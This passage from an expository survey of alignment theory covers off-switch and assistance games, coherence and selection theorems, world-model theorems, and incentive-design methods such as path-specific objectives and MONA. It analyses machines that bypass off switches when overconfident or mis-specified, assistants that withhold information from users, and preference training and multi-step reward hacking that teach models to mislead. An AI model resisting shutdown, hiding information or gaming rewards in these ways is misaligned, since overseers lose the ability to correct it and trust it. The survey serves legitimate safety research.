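*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to analyse when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the value of the information in her decision. The paper proves that deferring to a rational person is always strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

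Now let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε),

and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring beats acting only if ε < 1 − p, which means that the person's decision is wrong less often than the proposed action is bad.

| Probability the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
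|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 9.8 | 9.7 |

A machine that is 99% sure gains nothing by consulting someone who errs 2% of the time. In some cases a designer would want the machine to act without consulting the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

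A designer could preserve the machine's incentive to defer by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then sometimes defer when acting would be better. If the action is good 99% of the time and the machine believes the probability is 60%, it will defer even to someone who errs 30% of the time. Its average payoff will be 6.9, instead of the 9.8 it would get by acting on its own.

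### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results assume the machine's model is correct, although people need an off switch most when something in the machine has gone wrong. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A machine with this error prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no advice from the person can change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and she gets −50. Her expected value from the whole arrangement is at best −1.05.

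An off switch doesn't help if the faulty machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers force the machine to obey, the person can recommend the safe action and press the switch whenever the machine ignores her, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But this protection fails if the machine can take a route on which the switch doesn't work. The programmers could instead reward the machine for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes working machines shut down too.

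Carey says that an incorrect prior can cause the same failure. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine puts the probability that its action is good at 0.99 when it is really 0.6. It will bypass a person who errs 2% of the time and earn 2 on average, although deferring would have earned 5.8. A wrong model of the person can be just as harmful. If the machine correctly estimates 0.6 but thinks she errs 45% of the time, it will act because it values deferring at 1.5 and acting at 2.

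Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The machine would also need a reason to keep the module. Carey considers it feasible to provide one within the framework but does not demonstrate how.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct, but they left the problem of wrong models to future work. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) address this problem more fully in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a machine can stay responsive, even with an inaccurate model of the person, if it treats her actions as deliberate signals.

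In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the next block can go on top or at the side if the shape is an L, but must go at the side if it is the second shape. Suppose the robot starts out 80% confident that the person wants the L. If it expects her to ignore it, it assumes that she would choose the side half the time when building an L. Placing a block at the side therefore raises the probability of the second shape only from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%, and placing it on top rules that shape out. The robot completes an L in either case, and a person who wants the second shape can't prevent it.

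A robot that looks for signals in a person's actions reasons that someone who wanted an L would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt about which shape they want. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the other shape, so the person can get whichever shape they want.

This reply works even when the prior is badly skewed, provided that the prior gives the true goal some weight. It causes mistakes if the person isn't signalling, because someone who wants an L and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. It also doesn't answer Carey's own example. A machine with the sign error prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so it would make the same choice even if it knew θ exactly.

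### Building an assistant

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier games still had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the game in that paper has more than 10<sup>400</sup>.

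In this game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, with help from an assistant that cannot see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players one point, and each wrong change loses them one. The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and the algorithm uses these predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

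The researchers tested the assistants with two simulated builders, one that only imitated people and one that combined imitation with planning. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train an assistant to imitate an expert human helper.

| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
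| Imitation only | best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Several noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player had removed one or two wrong ones.

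These results show that an assistance game can train a useful assistant, but not that it beats RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline, because they saw no good way for people to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The fine-tuned assistant also learned by imitating only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could train with a simulated builder any number of times.

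The choice of simulated builder mattered a great deal. Builders trained only to maximize reward predicted people's moves badly and worked far too fast. One finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players. A builder that only imitated people predicted their moves well but finished just 41%. A builder that combined imitation with planning finished 75%, and assistants trained with it generally did best when paired with the other simulated builders. Laidlaw and colleagues could check the model of the human because they had given the players their goals. In ordinary use nobody knows the goal, and nobody can tell an unusual preference from a mistake by behaviour alone.

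### How well two learners can do

The Minecraft results don't guarantee anything about other games. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove what efficient algorithms can achieve when a human and an assistant play T rounds and both have to learn. The goal θ can change from round to round. The human sees it and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before responding. Their measure, assistance regret, compares the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

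regret<sub>α</sub> = α × (best pair's total reward) − (total reward earned).

With α = 1, the learners have to match the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their regret grows no faster than T<sup>3/4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair averaged 0.9 per round, the learners would be guaranteed an average of at least about 0.57 in the long run. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a new policy through her actions, regret grows only as T<sup>1/2</sup>. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces the shortfall per round from about 0.03 to 0.001.

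The difficulty comes from the number of possible policy pairs, which is 10<sup>20</sup> with ten goals and ten actions for each player. The algorithms avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's policy as a menu, with one response for each human action. The human picks the entry that best suits her current goal, and each further entry adds less value than it would have added to a shorter menu. This property makes an efficient approximation possible. But no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Particular games may be much easier.

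The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to observe the true reward after every round. In the original game, the assistant has to infer the reward from the human's actions. A deployed assistant would more likely receive a rating or a click, and optimizing that would bring back the problems of using a proxy for the true reward.

### What preference training leaves out

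In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) say that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games. An analyst can therefore compare ordinary preference training with the full game, even if the developers never had such a game in mind. The comparison below draws on Laidlaw and colleagues' account of RLHF.

| In the assistance game | In ordinary preference training |
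|---|---|
| The human acts alongside the machine and can teach it | Annotators judge responses from outside |
| The machine stays uncertain about the goal and learns during the interaction | Nothing rewards the model for staying uncertain about the user's goal |
| The reward depends on what the human wants | The reward depends on what annotators approve |
| The players plan for the whole interaction | Annotators compare conversations that differ only in the last message |

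The last difference helps explain why a model might guess when it should ask. Suppose a user requests "a short version" of a report. She wants a summary with probability 0.6 and the full text without its appendices with probability 0.4. The right version is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question takes away 0.1. Over the whole conversation, asking is therefore worth 0.9, while guessing that she wants a summary is worth 0.6 on average. But if annotators score only the next message and give a question 0.5 on average, less than the guess's 0.6, training will favour the guess.

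Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing RLHF with an assistance game played in conversation. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would still train the assistant on a proxy, the judge's verdict. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar game for assistants that decide when to ask for clarification. The assistant's model of the user differs from the one that plays the user in tests, so that the assistant can't rely on a perfect model.

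### When the machine gains by hiding information

The off-switch result also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

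| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, her best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, which earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and earn an average of 2. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

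Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person may still hide information from her. One reason is that people choose less reliably when options look close in value. Suppose plan A is always better than plan B, by 1 in half of all cases and by 9 in the rest, and the person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where d is the advantage she sees. If she knows the details, she picks A 73% of the time when the advantage is 1 and almost always when it is 9, for an average gain of 4.86. If she knows only the average advantage of 5, she picks A 99% of the time and gains 4.97 on average, so the assistant helps her slightly by withholding the details. Reward models commonly use the same formula to describe how people choose between responses.

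An assistant can also have an incentive to hide information to learn what someone wants. For example, a traveller is choosing between a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one, and her assistant will book her later trips. If the assistant tells her that the fast train is half price today, she may take it whichever train she usually prefers, and the assistant will learn little. If it hides the discount, her choice reveals whether she cares more about time or money, but she may miss out on the lower fare. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays the game optimally.

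The remaining reason is that hiding something can itself convey information. If an assistant hides a log file only when the backup is safe, a user who knows this can infer from the missing file that the backup is safe. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal solution always avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. However, that solution may require an unnatural code between the assistant and the user. They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities.

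An analyst who finds a model withholding information therefore can't conclude from that alone that its goals differ from the user's. But the more familiar danger in preference training is a model that gains approval in ways that harm the user. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

### Whether one reward can hold what people value

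Assistance games and RLHF both represent what a person wants as preferences that a reward function can score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a single utility scale ignores values people can't weigh against each other. For example, someone torn between two very different careers may be just as torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary. A machine that treats her hesitation as a sign of nearly equal utilities will expect the $100 to settle her choice. They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

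This criticism weakens the design more than the analysis. If no value of θ describes the user, a machine that learns θ and maximizes the reward will make trade-offs she would reject, however well it learns. Someone analysing preference training only has to assume that the training optimizes a numerical reward, which is true whether or not a number can represent what people value.

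## Selection theorems and what capable agents must have in common

Assistance games, AIXI and the main decision theories all describe agents that maximize expected utility. Many alignment researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would come to do the same even if nobody designed it to, because any other agent would sometimes throw away things it values. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) calls this the coherence argument and says the field had been discussing it for about fifteen years.

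### A money pump

Suppose an AI agent buys cloud computing for a company. It prefers provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $10 to switch to a provider it prefers. It starts with C. A broker offers it B, then A, then C, and the agent accepts each time. It now has C again but has paid $30, and the broker can repeat the same offers.

Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent's strategy is dominated, meaning another strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, refusing every offer would have left the company with the same provider and $30 more.

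The argument depends on which trades or bets are available. Someone has to offer all three switches, and the agent has to pay in something it always wants more of and care only about which provider and bank balance it ends up with. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, John Wentworth (2021) adds that the usual theorems justify a utility function only over outcomes the agent can bet on. Researchers often go on to use utility functions over whole states of the world, many of which no agent could bet on.

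Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that an agent may care about its whole history. The agent perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of purchases above and 0 to any other. As AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function of this kind. So knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't show that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

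A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's reasoning but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. The utility function that makes the circular purchases rational is as long as a record of them and doesn't help predict the next one, whereas a preference for cheap, fast computing is short to describe and does help predict purchases. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness addresses the same problem by having the analyst choose which variables the utility may depend on.

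Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments still imply a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, though not a certainty of it. In the example, an accountant who notices the circular purchases might have the agent retrained, and each correction would make it look more like an agent seeking a good provider at a low price. The strength of the pressure depends on who or what corrects the agent, which coherence theorems don't describe.

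### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that the theorems people cite don't prove that an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. He looks for a theorem that does prove this and finds none.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
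| Savage's theorem | The same for another set of axioms, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance weight | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

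The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The circular buyer violates transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. It rules out preferential gaps, like that of the person in the earlier example who is torn between two careers and remains torn when one offers an extra $100. An indifferent person would take that one.

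Suppose the buyer has such a gap between a fast provider and a private one. It starts with the fast provider and accepts a swap to the private one because it has no preference against the swap. For the same reason, it then accepts a swap back, even though it must now pay $10 more for the provider it started with.

Thornley points out that the gap permits both swaps but doesn't require either. The buyer could adopt a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the fast provider at the old price, it would refuse to buy it back at the higher price and would keep the private provider. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming,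 and it can plan ahead.

A committee can achieve something similar without the rule. If one member cares only about speed and another only about privacy, and each can veto a switch, the committee keeps whichever provider it has and never pays $10 for nothing. Wentworth suspects that many agents resemble such committees, with a set of utility functions instead of one.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms, claiming to find compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. But Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so the whole case depends on it.

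A commenter on Thornley's post complained that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that people can doubt. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors. The commenter has a point about the post's title, but Thornley's main objection still stands. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

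### From rational agents to selected agents

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, but an engineer wants to know what training will produce. Training might give the buyer complete preferences, Thornley's rule, or neither. With neither, the buyer would sometimes lose $10.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed studying this question through selection theorems, which show what properties a selection process such as training or evolution will favour in agents. He said in a comment that he wanted to know in what sense a bacterium approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock doesn't.

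Selection can favour behaviour that doesn't maximize expected value. Suppose gamblers can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. The more a gambler stakes on heads, the higher her expected wealth. But after 100 bets with 60 heads, a gambler who stakes half her money each time has 3% of her original wealth, while one who stakes a fifth has 7.5 times hers. The rule of choosing the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, here a fifth, is called the Kelly criterion. Over a long run of bets, gamblers who follow this rule will almost certainly come to own most of the money, whether or not they have a reason for following it.

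Selection may not find a better strategy even if one exists. If no broker makes the circular offer during training, the buyer's inconsistent preferences cost nothing. If a broker makes it once in 10,000 orders, the loss averages 0.3 cents per order. If the cost of an order also varies by about $50 for unrelated reasons, the average over 10,000 orders is uncertain by about 50 cents, which is too much to detect the loss. Training also changes a network in small steps, so the network may never reach consistent preferences if the first steps towards them make the agent worse.

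Wentworth expects the most important selection theorems to be about optima that are broad, meaning that performance holds up under small changes to the system's parameters, and robust, meaning that it holds up under small changes to the environment. Selection can find broad optima because the designs near them are also good. It tends to favour robust optima because it tests designs in only a limited sample of situations.

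Wentworth also expects broad optima to be modular, with parts that have little effect on one another, but one of his arguments seems to contain a sign error. Consider two parameters near their best values. Let a and b measure how sharply performance falls as each one moves, and let c measure how much they interact. The matrix of second derivatives then has determinant ab − c², which is largest when c is zero. A larger determinant means a narrower peak, but Wentworth concludes that the peak is broadest when c is zero. With a = b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.9 reduces the determinant from 1 to 0.19, and the area of parameter settings within a given loss grows by a factor of 1/√0.19, or about 2.3.

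His other evidence, which doesn't depend on this calculation, comes from simulations in which systems evolved separate modules when their goals varied in a modular way. He knew of no general theorem that explained this result.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, published as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", establishes much less than its title suggests, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call that policy a model.

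Suppose a device must use a blind to keep a room equally dark in all weather. It can do this perfectly by closing the blind every day. This policy is deterministic, so it counts as a model of the weather, even though the device does the same thing in sun and rain.

In Wentworth's repaired version, the "gooder regulator" theorem, the agent must store information before it knows how it will use it. For example, a device might read a barometer in the morning, keep only a short note, and be told in the afternoon which of many weather-related decisions it has to make. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the shortest note that always lets it decide as well as it could with the full reading is the probability of rain given that reading. The agent in the repaired theorem therefore has real beliefs, but Wentworth calls the limit on how much information it can keep somewhat artificial, and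 the theorem includes no selection process.

### A world model from competence

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which one it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a). They define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

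The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can also specify an action. A sequence of n such goals has depth n. An agent may also be given several sequences and need to complete only one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

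A policy π has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

P<sub>π</sub>(ψ achieved) ≥ (1 − δ) × max<sub>π′</sub> P<sub>π′</sub>(ψ achieved).

This limits regret as a proportion of the best possible result. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals, and its first move reveals its choice. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 0.3 probability of gripping a parcel on each attempt. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks the robot either to turn left and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts, or to turn right and then succeed in more than k. The robot can't change its probability of success, so it should turn in the direction that goes with the more probable result.

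| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, and the observer estimates the probability as 0.3. A less competent robot might turn left at k = 2. That would reduce its chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a loss of 38%, so a robot with δ = 0.4 could make this mistake and the estimate would be 0.2. Turning left at k = 1 would reduce its chance of success by more than δ allows. The robot's competence therefore limits how wrong the estimate can be.

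Each attempt adds two to the depth and the first turn adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For any δ below 1 and any n above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂<sub>ss′</sub>(a) − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)| ≤ √(2P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)(1 − P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For goals of depth n = 101 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. Lowering this limit to 0.001 would require the same failure rate on goals of depth 22,000. Ordinary competence is therefore weak evidence that an agent accurately estimates the probability of rare accidents.

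Even an agent that fails often must encode probabilities accurately if it can handle deep enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.99 need only be a hundredth as successful as the best policy, but if it achieves this on goals of depth 9,001, it must still encode a probability of 0.5 to within 0.075.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then tried to reconstruct the environment from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

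| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovery worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. The average error also fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

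Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over the 100 combinations of state and action, the agent sees each combination about 100 times. An agent that estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials will be wrong by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error at depth 600.

However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but not of the more surprising claim that agents built without a model acquire one.

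The method would also be slow in a large environment, because the observer has to question the agent about every combination of state, action and next state. This environment has 2,000 combinations, but one with a million states and 100 actions would have 10<sup>14</sup>.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result for agents whose goals have a depth of 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action.

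Suppose the warehouse robot has two grippers and always uses the left one when it has a single attempt. This is optimal if the left gripper works 90% of the time and the right one 80%. It is also optimal if they work 2% and 1% of the time, or if they are equally good. The robot only needs to pick an action that is at least as good as any other. For longer goals, it must compare different numbers of successes, which requires the probabilities.

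### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

The result is weaker for agents that can choose at random. An agent that chooses between left and right by coin toss achieves every either-or goal above with probability 0.5, since one of the two results must happen. That is at least half the best possible rate, so the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5 even though it knows nothing about the gripper. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The limit on the error also rises, from 0.075 to 0.12 in the earlier case with n = 101, δ = 0.1 and a probability of 0.5.

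The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the parcel, try to grip it and return, as often as the goal requires, perhaps without ever noticing. The robot needs knowledge only for its first turn. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe wouldn't need to know the true probabilities.

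This explanation also shows how special the goals in the original proof are. Asking the agent whether at most k of 50 attempts will succeed is close to asking for its estimate of the probability of success. The goals are also enormous when written out, because they list every acceptable sequence of successes and failures, and 50 attempts have about 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences.

Cifuentes removes the second difficulty for agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below 0.5. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, such as one successful grip or a run of failures. If each grip succeeds with probability 0.3, three failures in a row (0.34) are more likely than one success, but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. A robot that switches from choosing the failures to choosing the success at four shows that the probability lies between 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow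 the range, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

### What competence does and doesn't reveal

The main advantage over coherence theorems is that the starting assumption is competence, which an evaluator can measure. Savage's theorem instead requires an agent to rank all its possible actions consistently, and Richens and colleagues note that most current systems don't meet such conditions. The theorem also concerns only the beliefs that would make sense of the agent's choices, and an observer may be able to find such beliefs even for an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. An agent can't be competent at long goals without information about the real environment.

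Competence at so many goals is still a strong assumption. The proof needs only about n of them, and Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also work. Nobody has yet shown that the tasks developers use to train or test language models form such a set.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model. A robot could store the correct first turn for every either-or goal in a table. An observer could recover the gripper's probability from that table, even though the robot never calculates with it or plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model. An agent that plans badly might also know more than its choices reveal, and studying its internal activity might recover what this method misses.

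A variation could help an analyst who cares about the agent's beliefs. If she assumes that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it, she can use the same questions to recover the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. But this variation assumes that the agent has a model, which the main theorem proves.

Finally, the recovered model may lack the causal arrows that an influence diagram requires. Suppose a pump's pressure gauge and its warning lamp always change together. An agent can reach every goal by predicting how both will respond to its actions, without knowing which one controls the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone disconnects them. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore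 takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

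## When analysis becomes design

Analysts use influence diagrams to predict what someone else's system will do, but people first used them to make their own decisions. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The usual method, a decision tree, gives every sequence of events its own branch, and the region had too many possible sequences to draw. Ten uncertain events with three outcomes each produce 59,049 branches. If each event depends on at most two others, an influence diagram needs only ten nodes and at most 180 probabilities.

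The diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents them as descriptions that computers can process and people without technical training can read. Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005) explains that this founding paper had previously existed only as a 1981 technical report. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* calls the diagrams ubiquitous, but *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* says they had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning, because they at first lacked formal foundations for tasks such as efficient inference. Even so, Horvitz reports that engineers used them to build automated decision systems. This was well before alignment researchers used them to predict what machines would do.

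When Everitt and colleagues adapted the diagrams for prediction in 2021, they kept the decision-maker who maximizes expected utility. But they required every arrow to represent a causal relationship, which the older diagrams did not. They had already proposed in their 2019 paper that, as well as prediction, the diagrams could help people design algorithms with better incentives.

### Leaving one path out of the score

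Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned that proposal into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and ā is some default action, the agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value of

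U<sub>π, Z<sub>ā</sub>, a</sub>.

This is the utility if the agent takes a and then follows policy π, while Z takes the values it would have had after ā. No path runs from the decision through Z to this utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The recommender redesign that scored posts against readers' original opinions is a special case in which Z stays fixed at its starting value.

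In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. The path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person were still on the short route, so it takes the long one. If the designers could assign a penalty of 11 to the push, pushing would earn −1 in total, and a normal reward function would be enough. The method is for cases where nobody can specify that penalty. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to the person's position but avoids using it as a means.

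Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects on the delicate part are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They say that examples can disprove stability but that proving it is an open problem.

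The method also needs a value for Z<sub>ā</sub>. When effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot get this value from experiments alone and need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid this difficulty by removing the future from the score altogether. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that the designers would not want, and at least two of the steps are needed for it to work. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the two training methods favour the action a with the highest value of

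ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

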